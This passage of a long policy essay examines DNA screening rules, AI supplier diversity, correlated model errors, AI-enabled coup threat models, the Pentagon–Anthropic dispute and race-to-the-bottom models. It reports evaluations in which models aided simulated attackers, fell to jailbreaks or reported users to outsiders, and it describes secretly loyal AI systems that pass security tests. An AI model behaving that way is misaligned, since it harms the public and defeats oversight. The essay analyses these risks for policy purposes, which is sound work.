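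The biggest gap is that private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. The policy says its implementation should encourage screening of all orders, but it has no means of enforcing this. Certification may even make it easier to identify suppliers that don't qualify, because researchers have to know which ones do and an attacker can probably find out too. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for the older benchtop machines.

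Testing by NIST is a clear improvement on self-certification, but NIST will also maintain the official list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them. If every certified supplier relies on the same list, a dangerous sequence missing from it could get past all of them, a common-cause failure. Suppliers can reduce that risk by running a second tool that works differently. NIST also has to do this work quickly and without guaranteed funding, a concern raised by Drew Endy of Stanford University. The government's record on deadlines is poor. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that the policy came 15 months late and that, at the start of October, the government had still not issued promised guidance for a stricter standard due on the 13th.

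Only Congress can close the funding gap for the whole country. A Senate bill introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill on the same subject went to committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Major US suppliers support legislation that covers the whole market. In June, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result soon after its next term begins in January 2027.

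The case for a general law is strong. It would remove the advantage that careless suppliers now have, and much of the industry already does what the law would require. California has considered its own bill, but a customer can easily order DNA from another state.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

A customer can also order from another country. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) reports that the UK, the EU and New Zealand have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening. The UK began with voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act at the end of 2025, and Hospodářské noviny's *Biotech Act má zastavit odliv firem z Evropy* reported that it was going through the European Parliament in September 2026. It was still a proposal when an Austrian parliamentary committee debated it on 7 October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss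 des Bundesrats* (2026). That debate was mainly about competitiveness and red tape, so biosecurity may not determine when the Act passes.

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for selling to the US market could lead suppliers in other countries to adopt screening without a treaty. This seems plausible for large exporters that want American universities as customers, but such requirements give suppliers with only local or private customers no reason to change.

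Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics. These defences cannot prevent an attack, but they would help if someone found a supplier that did not screen or made a pathogen without ordering DNA. They would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth paying for even if AI never helps anyone build a weapon.

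## Several suppliers instead of one

Choice among suppliers can weaken a safeguard, as when a DNA customer looks for a supplier that does not screen, but with AI models it can also protect people. Competition lets customers switch, spreads power, and gives companies a motive to find faults in each other's models. A market can provide one of these benefits without the others. For example, customers can switch between two American companies, but one government can restrict both.

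### When a supplier disappears

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The update hit less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them ran essential services, so CrowdStrike's market share understated how much depended on its software. Its many competitors were little help that day, because a customer cannot replace the security software on a computer that will not start. Competition protects against a sudden failure only if the customer already has a second supplier ready.

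AI customers faced a milder test in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 after the US export order. Developers had adopted the model quickly. Within days, it was getting 22% as many requests as Claude Opus 4.8 on Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models (Vercel, 2026). TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* noted that the disruption was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Customers could also go back to Opus 4.8. Because this easiest replacement was also Anthropic's, the episode gives little evidence of how well customers would have coped with losing all of the company's models.

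Rivals tried to benefit. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.2 within a day of the order and told foreign customers that they could not rely on American models, according to *Investor and Informant*, a commentator's newsletter article. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, also saw an opening for Chinese companies. Two weeks after its release, GLM-5.2 was among the most used models on Vercel's gateway, where open-weight models handled 29% of tokens, up from 11% in April. The shutdown probably explains only part of that rise, because it is measured from two months earlier and also reflects low prices.

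A second American supplier would not protect a foreign customer against another export order. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported alarm among European and Canadian leaders about this. Large European companies sped up efforts to spread their risk among several suppliers, and the order drew attention to local options, according to a Reuters report relayed in Shafaqna's *Europe looks to break free from US AI reliance*. A downloaded open-weight model would also be beyond the reach of such an order.

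TechTarget's experts advise companies to list every decision that depends on a model and to keep alternatives they can swap in quickly. Besides signing a second contract, a company has to test the backup on its own work, and again whenever either model changes, because two models may respond differently to the same instructions. Many companies will be tempted to put off this testing until they need the backup.

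### Rivals as testers

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so the other could finish its tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves rather than the products most customers used.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most labour-intensive test, a version of Claude built to help with any request used 250 starting prompts to invent situations and play the user. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations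 of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their instructions encouraged it, they often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make bombs and drugs, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst conversations, models doubted a user's apparent delusions at first but later encouraged them.

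In its half of the evaluation, OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more up.

The public may have learned more from the exchange than the companies did. OpenAI said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, though it valued some unfamiliar tests, such as one for whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders. But customers learned about GPT-4.1's behaviour from a company with no reason to play it down.

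The check was weak in other ways too. The models were already on sale, so the findings could not stop their release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the findings came out. Anthropic's tools were built for Claude and passed commands as plain text, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also could not use its tests that relied on a model's private reasoning, because it had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reused attacks that people had developed against its own models, which may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

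The arrangement also depended on goodwill. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access over a terms-of-use dispute soon after the tests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of their testing because they take so much organizing. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run could have a wider effect.

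A rival can also find a flaw without being invited to look, as Amazon did with Fable 5. *Investor and Informant* says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury secretary about it the evening before the order, and that at least five other companies contacted officials. This account comes from one commentator. Amazon sells competing models, but it is also Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud supplier, so its motives are hard to guess. The flaw was real, though. Competition gives a company good reason to look for flaws in a rival's model, but for the same reason somebody else should judge how serious they are.

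### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Customers may also hope to use several suppliers at once, with one company's model checking another's work. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other. The study also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions.

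Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They then measured how much reliability improved when several programs voted on each answer. In both studies the models' mistakes overlapped far more than chance would predict:

| What was measured | By chance or with independent errors | Observed |
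|---|---|---|
| Two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong (71 models) | 33% | 60% |
| The same, on the larger leaderboard (349 models) | 13% | 42% |
| Applicants rejected by all of 20 employers, each using a different model | 0.3% | About 20% |
| Share of the possible gain from voting that five programs achieve | 100% | 44% |

The 0.3% figure for employers is the chance that all 20 reject the same person if each interviews a random quarter of the applicants (0.75²⁰). The true rate should be higher because some applicants really are unsuitable, but a person whom one model undervalues clearly has less chance of a second opinion than you would expect from the number of employers.

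Using models from different companies helped somewhat. In the programming study, five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the possible gain from voting, while mixed groups achieved 44%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites another experiment in which a vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and found moderate to high correlations between their results (about 0.38 to 0.65), so each model still got some problems right that another got wrong.

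The studies disagree about whether models' errors overlap more or less as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The disagreement may be partly because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer, and good models may choose a wrong answer only when it is especially plausible. Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests. The models in both studies are now well behind the best, so neither result settles how today's models behave.

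A customer can choose two models that are less likely to fail together by measuring how different they are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two models write in similar patterns, a file containing both sets of answers compresses better. They corrected for how often each character appeared, then checked how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failures in this way, so two models that seem to disagree in conversation may still make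 the same mistakes.

If one company's service goes down, a rival's model can take over even if it would make the same mistakes. But when models share errors, a customer who uses the rival to check the first model's work has less protection than it seems, as does a government that assumes five suppliers will not all give the same bad advice. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it made the same mistakes. This also limits how far developers can rely on a rival's model to grade their safety tests.

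### Keeping power dispersed

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes the most worrying case for dispersing capability. It argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. The report describes three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

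- Military or political leaders replace people with AI systems loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project builds systems, such as military robots, that are secretly loyal to him and pass security tests.
- A few senior people have sole access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Competition is a good safeguard against the third danger, exclusive access, which ends once a rival has a comparable model. It is a partial safeguard against the second, hidden loyalties. A government that buys from several companies avoids having the same hidden loyalty in every system, and one company's staff or models could inspect another's work. This protection would be weaker if all the suppliers had built on the same open-weight model, because a loyalty hidden in that model might survive in every version.

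Competition offers almost no protection against the first danger, because a leader who wants obedient AI needs only one willing supplier, and a market with more suppliers is more likely to contain one.

In their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) combine competition with other safeguards. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several groups. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Wider sharing makes leaks more likely. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in the fields that matter for a coup, so past coups are limited evidence for or against it.

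### How a buyer went round one supplier's limits

Until February 2026, only Anthropic had supplied AI for the US defence department's classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). Anthropic did not allow the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either, but would accept no limits beyond those in US law. On 23 February, another developer, xAI, agreed to let the department use its Grok model on classified systems for "all lawful uses".

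The next day the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and demanded a model "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", Reason (2026) reported. If the company refused, he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on US systems. Anthropic refused. That Friday President Trump banned federal agencies from contracting with the company, and the government applied the label, which it had never given to an American firm. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems, according to Fortune (2026).

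The department officially labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 5 March. The label barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the military, though Amodei said they could still use it elsewhere (Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models (Defense News' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’*). Having several suppliers protects a customer when one fails, but it also made it easy for the department to punish a supplier whose terms it disliked.

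It is less clear how much freedom the department gained from OpenAI. Altman said their agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He said the department already "reflects them in law and policy" (The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026)). If these limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the department accepted terms from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for requiring. But limits that only repeat current law and policy may change when the government changes either. The xAI agreement is a clearer example, because it allows "all lawful uses" and so leaves xAI no limits of its own. Once xAI had signed, Anthropic could keep Claude out of the disputed uses but could not prevent them.

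The department reasonably argues that voters choose the government, not its suppliers, so a company should not overrule the government on lawful military work. Even so, the dispute shows a limit to how well dispersed power protects against coups. Coups are difficult because people can refuse to take part, and a refusal matters less when the buyer can find a replacement within hours.

Anthropic also benefited somewhat from competition. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States during the dispute, and Altman called the government's use of the label an "extremely scary precedent". Public support can offset some of what a company loses by refusing, but it does not oblige the next supplier to refuse, so a limit meant to hold against a determined buyer has to apply to every supplier.

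### Will there still be several suppliers?

All of these benefits disappear if one company takes the whole market. The main reason to expect this is that training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. Suppose training costs $2 billion and running the model costs $2 per million tokens. To break even, a company that sells 1,000 trillion tokens has to charge $4 per million, while a rival with a quarter of the sales has to charge $10. The leader can then spend its profits on a better model, and if AI speeds up AI research, the better model will help build the next one.

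The main reason to doubt this is that followers do not have to spend as much as the leader. If the rival can learn from published research and open weights, and train a comparable model a few months later for $200 million, it breaks even at $2.80 and can undercut the leader. These figures are invented, but Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026.

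Vercel's July index supports both sides. Anthropic received 61% of customers' spending for 32% of the tokens, while open-weight models received under 4% for 29%, so Anthropic's customers paid about 14 times as much per token. Customers evidently had cheap alternatives and still paid for the leader, particularly in high-stakes work.

A common measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Under US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Anthropic's share of spending alone contributes 3,721. Measured by tokens, the squared shares of the three largest suppliers, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, total about 2,100. But these figures come from a single gateway used by software developers, and they cover one point in time, so they cannot show whether the leader will keep its position.

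People who expect a monopoly have reason to regulate the leading developer somewhat like a power company, by guaranteeing access on fair terms and setting safety standards that do not depend on customers being able to leave. They also have reason to block deals that tie developers to the large cloud companies. *Investor and Informant* reports that Britain's competition authority examined Amazon's relationship with Anthropic in 2024 and cleared it. People who expect competition to last would rather keep it easy for developers to enter the market and for customers to switch suppliers. They tend to oppose restrictions on open weights, as the companies that signed July's open letter did, and to worry about rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow.

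At present the second view has better support, since customers have several strong models to choose from. However, it depends on followers catching up cheaply, and several other safeguards raise their costs, including delaying the release of open weights, blocking distillation and guarding research ideas. In the example above, a rival that could no longer learn from the leader would have to charge $10 again.

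## Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and the pressure of rivalry

Rivals that catch up cheaply protect customers from a monopoly, but they also put pressure on each developer not to slow down. A developer that stops to improve its safeguards may lose customers and influence to one that carries on. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models, and gave this pressure as its main reason.

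### What the pledge said

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, meaning a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had requirements for guarding the weights and releasing the model. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay releases, or both if its ability to build stronger models outstripped its ability to meet those requirements.

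Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. It also planned to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic also would not treat a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models as an excuse for creating one itself, so as to avoid a race to the bottom. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

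That exception later grew, and by 2025 Anthropic's policy accepted much of the excuse that the 2023 version had rejected. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a pause in some cases, but a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger. It promised that in such a case it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

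### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind the model | Pause training or delay release | Use temporary safeguards; pause or withdraw the model if necessary | No general duty to pause |
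| A rival is less careful | Keep the safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | May lower them | Keep the existing safeguards; stronger ones depend largely on rivals |
| Protection of weights against states | Left mostly for a later version | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |

Anthropic still commits to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that its catastrophic risks are contained. In this second situation, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were at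 least as good.

Neither situation seems likely soon. GPT-5.5 quickly matched Claude Mythos on a range of cyber tests, so clear evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to find. The second condition depends on the least careful frontier competitor. If xAI were about to build a highly capable model as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5, Anthropic would have no duty to wait.

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are creating much the same risk anyway.

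In version 3.1, which took effect in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. It suspended some of its riskier training that summer, so dropping the promise did not end all restraint. But customers and governments can no longer point to a rule that requires Anthropic to pause.

### Why Anthropic changed it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy was not working. First, tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could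 hardly meet the highest requirements alone, and here Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

The policy document also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

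Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the old rules were distorting Anthropic's assessments, because if staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to stop work for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed them, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

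The danger he describes is real. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that ruling this out required increasingly subjective judgements. Two weeks later its new policy dropped that threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing to rewrite the policy for about a year, so the timing may be a coincidence.

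However, his argument doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the penalty. A company under pressure to reach a convenient verdict could keep the penalty and let someone else give the verdict. Anthropic has moved a little towards this. Since April, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk.

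Karnofsky also disagrees with the official account that the race is a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity to overtake them. A credible agreement could persuade everyone to slow down if the official account is right, but if Karnofsky is right, some companies would refuse or break the agreement, and only an outside authority could make them slow down.

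### The critics' reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the power to revise the policy and that the pause was only implied, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it was binding. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, so that it could not back out later.

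"Implied" is too weak a word for the 2023 policy, which listed pausing training among its initial commitments. It better fits the 2025 version, which included an exception in case rivals were careless. But Anthropic put that exception in a footnote, and people who had relied on the main promise had good reason to feel misled.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, worry more about the practical effect. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company believed its own warnings, because it would have required a sacrifice. A report that describes a high risk and then justifies the release would attract much less attention. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many based on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken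 their own without adding reports and a roadmap as Anthropic did.

Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have kept the promise if that meant falling behind. They think it would probably have used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They prefer a weaker but honest policy to a strong one that the company would abandon under pressure, but think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action will work.

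That last criticism is the most important. Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause is also an argument for a rule that binds its competitors. The stronger the argument is, the less sense it makes to rely on any developer's voluntary policy, including Anthropic's new one.

### How a race can reduce safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described the underlying problem with a simple mathematical model in which n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning.

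A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, and all the other teams choose safety s. If p is one team's chance of winning when it chooses safety x, its expected payoff is

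px + (1 − p)(1 − e)s.

Raising x by a small amount has two effects. It makes the team's own victory safer, which is worth p per unit of safety. It also lowers the team's chance of winning by 1/μ per unit, because capability is spread evenly over a range of width μ. When all teams choose the same safety level, each has p = 1/n and loses es whenever victory passes to a rival. The benefit and the cost balance when

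1/n = es/μ, so s = μ/(ne),

with a maximum of 1.

When μ = 1 and enmity (e) is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it gains less from making its victory safe. Halving enmity to 0.5 would bring two teams to full safety but raise five teams only to 0.4.

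In this model, both teams end up with a result that neither wants. If both chose full safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cut its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 68% and its expected payoff to 0.544. Its rival would then have a reason to cut safety too. Once both have reached 0.5, neither can gain by changing its safety level alone, and each has an expected payoff of 0.25.

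Several assumptions produce this result:

- Safety always slows a team down. If customers preferred safer systems, a team could gain by adding safety.
- The winner takes everything, and only the winner's safety matters. In reality a developer in fourth place could also cause a disaster.
- The teams choose once, so they cannot watch each other and respond.
- Nobody can enforce an agreement.

The spread of capability, μ, also affects how much safety teams choose. If μ is 2 instead of 1, luck and skill affect the outcome more, cutting safety gives a team less of an advantage, and two teams with e = 1 choose full safety.

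### What is one team's promise worth?

The formula assumes that every team chooses freely, but the same model can be used to test Anthropic's claim about pausing alone. Suppose one of two teams binds itself to full safety before the other decides, with μ and e still at 1. The rival's best choice is then a safety level of about 0.82. It does not need to cut safety further, because it already has an advantage. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and the expected payoff of the team that made the promise rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

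This only works if the team cannot take the promise back. Once the rival has chosen 0.82, the first team would gain by cutting its own safety, and a rival that expects this has less reason to hold back. The freedom to revise a policy, which Karnofsky considers essential, therefore weakens the promise's effect on the rival.

With five teams, a promise reduces the risk far less. The other four raise their safety from 0.2 to about 0.25, almost exactly what they would choose if the fifth team had left the race. The chance of disaster falls only from 80% to 75%, and the team that keeps its promise almost never wins.

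The frontier in 2026 looks more like the second case, with at least three strong American developers and several others not far behind. The model therefore supports Anthropic's view that pausing alone would achieve little, but not the stronger claim that it could make the world less safe, because a pause slightly lowers the risk even with five teams. That claim holds only if the developer that pauses is more careful than those that replace it, or does safety research that others would not. Anthropic believes both about itself, and critics have reason to ask for evidence.

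### What newer models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both how fast developers go and how careful they are. In the main example, three labs advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research makes the models more capable, and time spent on safety research makes each later stage less dangerous.

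A lab that moves faster collects its rewards sooner, has a better chance of beating its rivals to the commercial prize, and bears only part of the extra danger it creates, because a catastrophe would destroy every lab's business. In the example, racing labs complete the journey in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%.

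Those percentages are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the numbers illustrative. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the rivalry to produce that share rather than measuring it. In the model, impatience and the shared danger account for less than a tenth of the pressure needed to produce that much research, and rivalry accounts for the rest. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to drive such a race, not whether it is that strong.

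The comparison between policies is more useful. Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies voluntarily agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much by going faster. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the model's estimated chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the 4.1% under a common rule on speed. Gan also finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

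Gan summarizes two other models from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that face the same risk of disaster, and find that they can race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high enough. This result is more hopeful than Armstrong and colleagues', but it helps only if the firms recognize the danger in time, and Anthropic's experience with its biology tests suggests that they might not.

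The models also give different results on secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to gamble, but firms that deal with each other repeatedly also need to see whether their rivals are keeping their side of a bargain. Outside inspectors could help with both problems by confirming that each developer is respecting a limit without revealing who is ahead.

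### When competition improves safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about competition, but for a different kind of danger. It considers one developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Safety training reduces these losses, so a safer firm can sell more.

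A firm that invests in safety takes part of its gain from its rivals. In an example calculated from Tsoy's equations, two firms have equal costs and fairly similar products, and each makes a profit of 40. If one uses safety training to cut its costs by a fifth, its profit rises to about 64, before paying for the training, while its rival's falls to about 35. The firm gains about 24, but the industry as a whole gains only about 19. This is why Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profit.

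The result applies less well to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are suppliers in this model. A supplier may invest too little in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit of a safer AI model. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency pays for its chatbot's mistakes, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a user looking for help with a weapon would prefer the less safe product.

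Competition can therefore improve safety when customers notice failures and can punish developers for them, and reduce it when the harm falls mostly on other people or becomes visible too late. Both effects apply to jailbreak protection, because a bank may want a model that ignores hostile instructions but gains little when the same model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

In all these models, what is best for one company is often not best for companies together, let alone for the public. The models also suggest that minimum standards for everyone work better than individual restraint. Tsoy finds that such standards raise safety investment, though very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

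None of these papers tests whether real developers cut safety work when a rival gets closer. A good test would need records of how long each company spent on testing, how many problems it left unfixed and what it knew about its rivals at the time. The cases from 2026 are only anecdotes. OpenAI did not obviously lose its place in the market after its pauses, so short pauses may hurt developers' market position less than they fear. But little can be inferred from this about a pause of several years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

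### Slowing down together

If a developer achieves little by pausing alone, developers could try to slow down together. In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

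The companies acted alone only on the step that does not require them to slow down, much as the race models would predict. Inspectors are still a useful start, because companies will not keep to a speed limit unless they can check that others do too. But inspection alone would give companies better information about the race without slowing it.

A second approach is to make losing less bad, which lowers e in Armstrong's model. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This could prevent a dangerous final sprint. However, OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values and safety were good enough, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars would have a strong reason to decide they were not.

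Gan suggests having every lab publish its research findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and some labs would withhold their best ideas. Openness would also give people outside the agreement access to dangerous abilities, so it might replace a race between companies with a misuse problem.

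Foreign developers make all these approaches harder. If American companies alone agreed to stop for a year, Chinese companies, which are only months behind, could overtake them. A short pause to fix a specific problem would be much easier to sustain, and agreeing to one might still be valuable after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

### When safety cooperation looks like a cartel

Competitors that agree to slow down may also run into antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to supply less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four concerns: limits on output, price fixing, dividing up a market, and sharing commercially sensitive information.

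Suppose three developers agree to delay their next models for six months while they fix a safety problem. Customers have to keep using older models, and the developers face less pressure to cut prices. A cartel that wanted to protect its profits could make the same agreement and call it a safety measure. Regulators therefore have good reason to be suspicious, even when the developers are sincere.

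Felstead lists several forms of cooperation. The ratings in this table are rough judgements about how much each would ease the race and how much legal risk it would carry.

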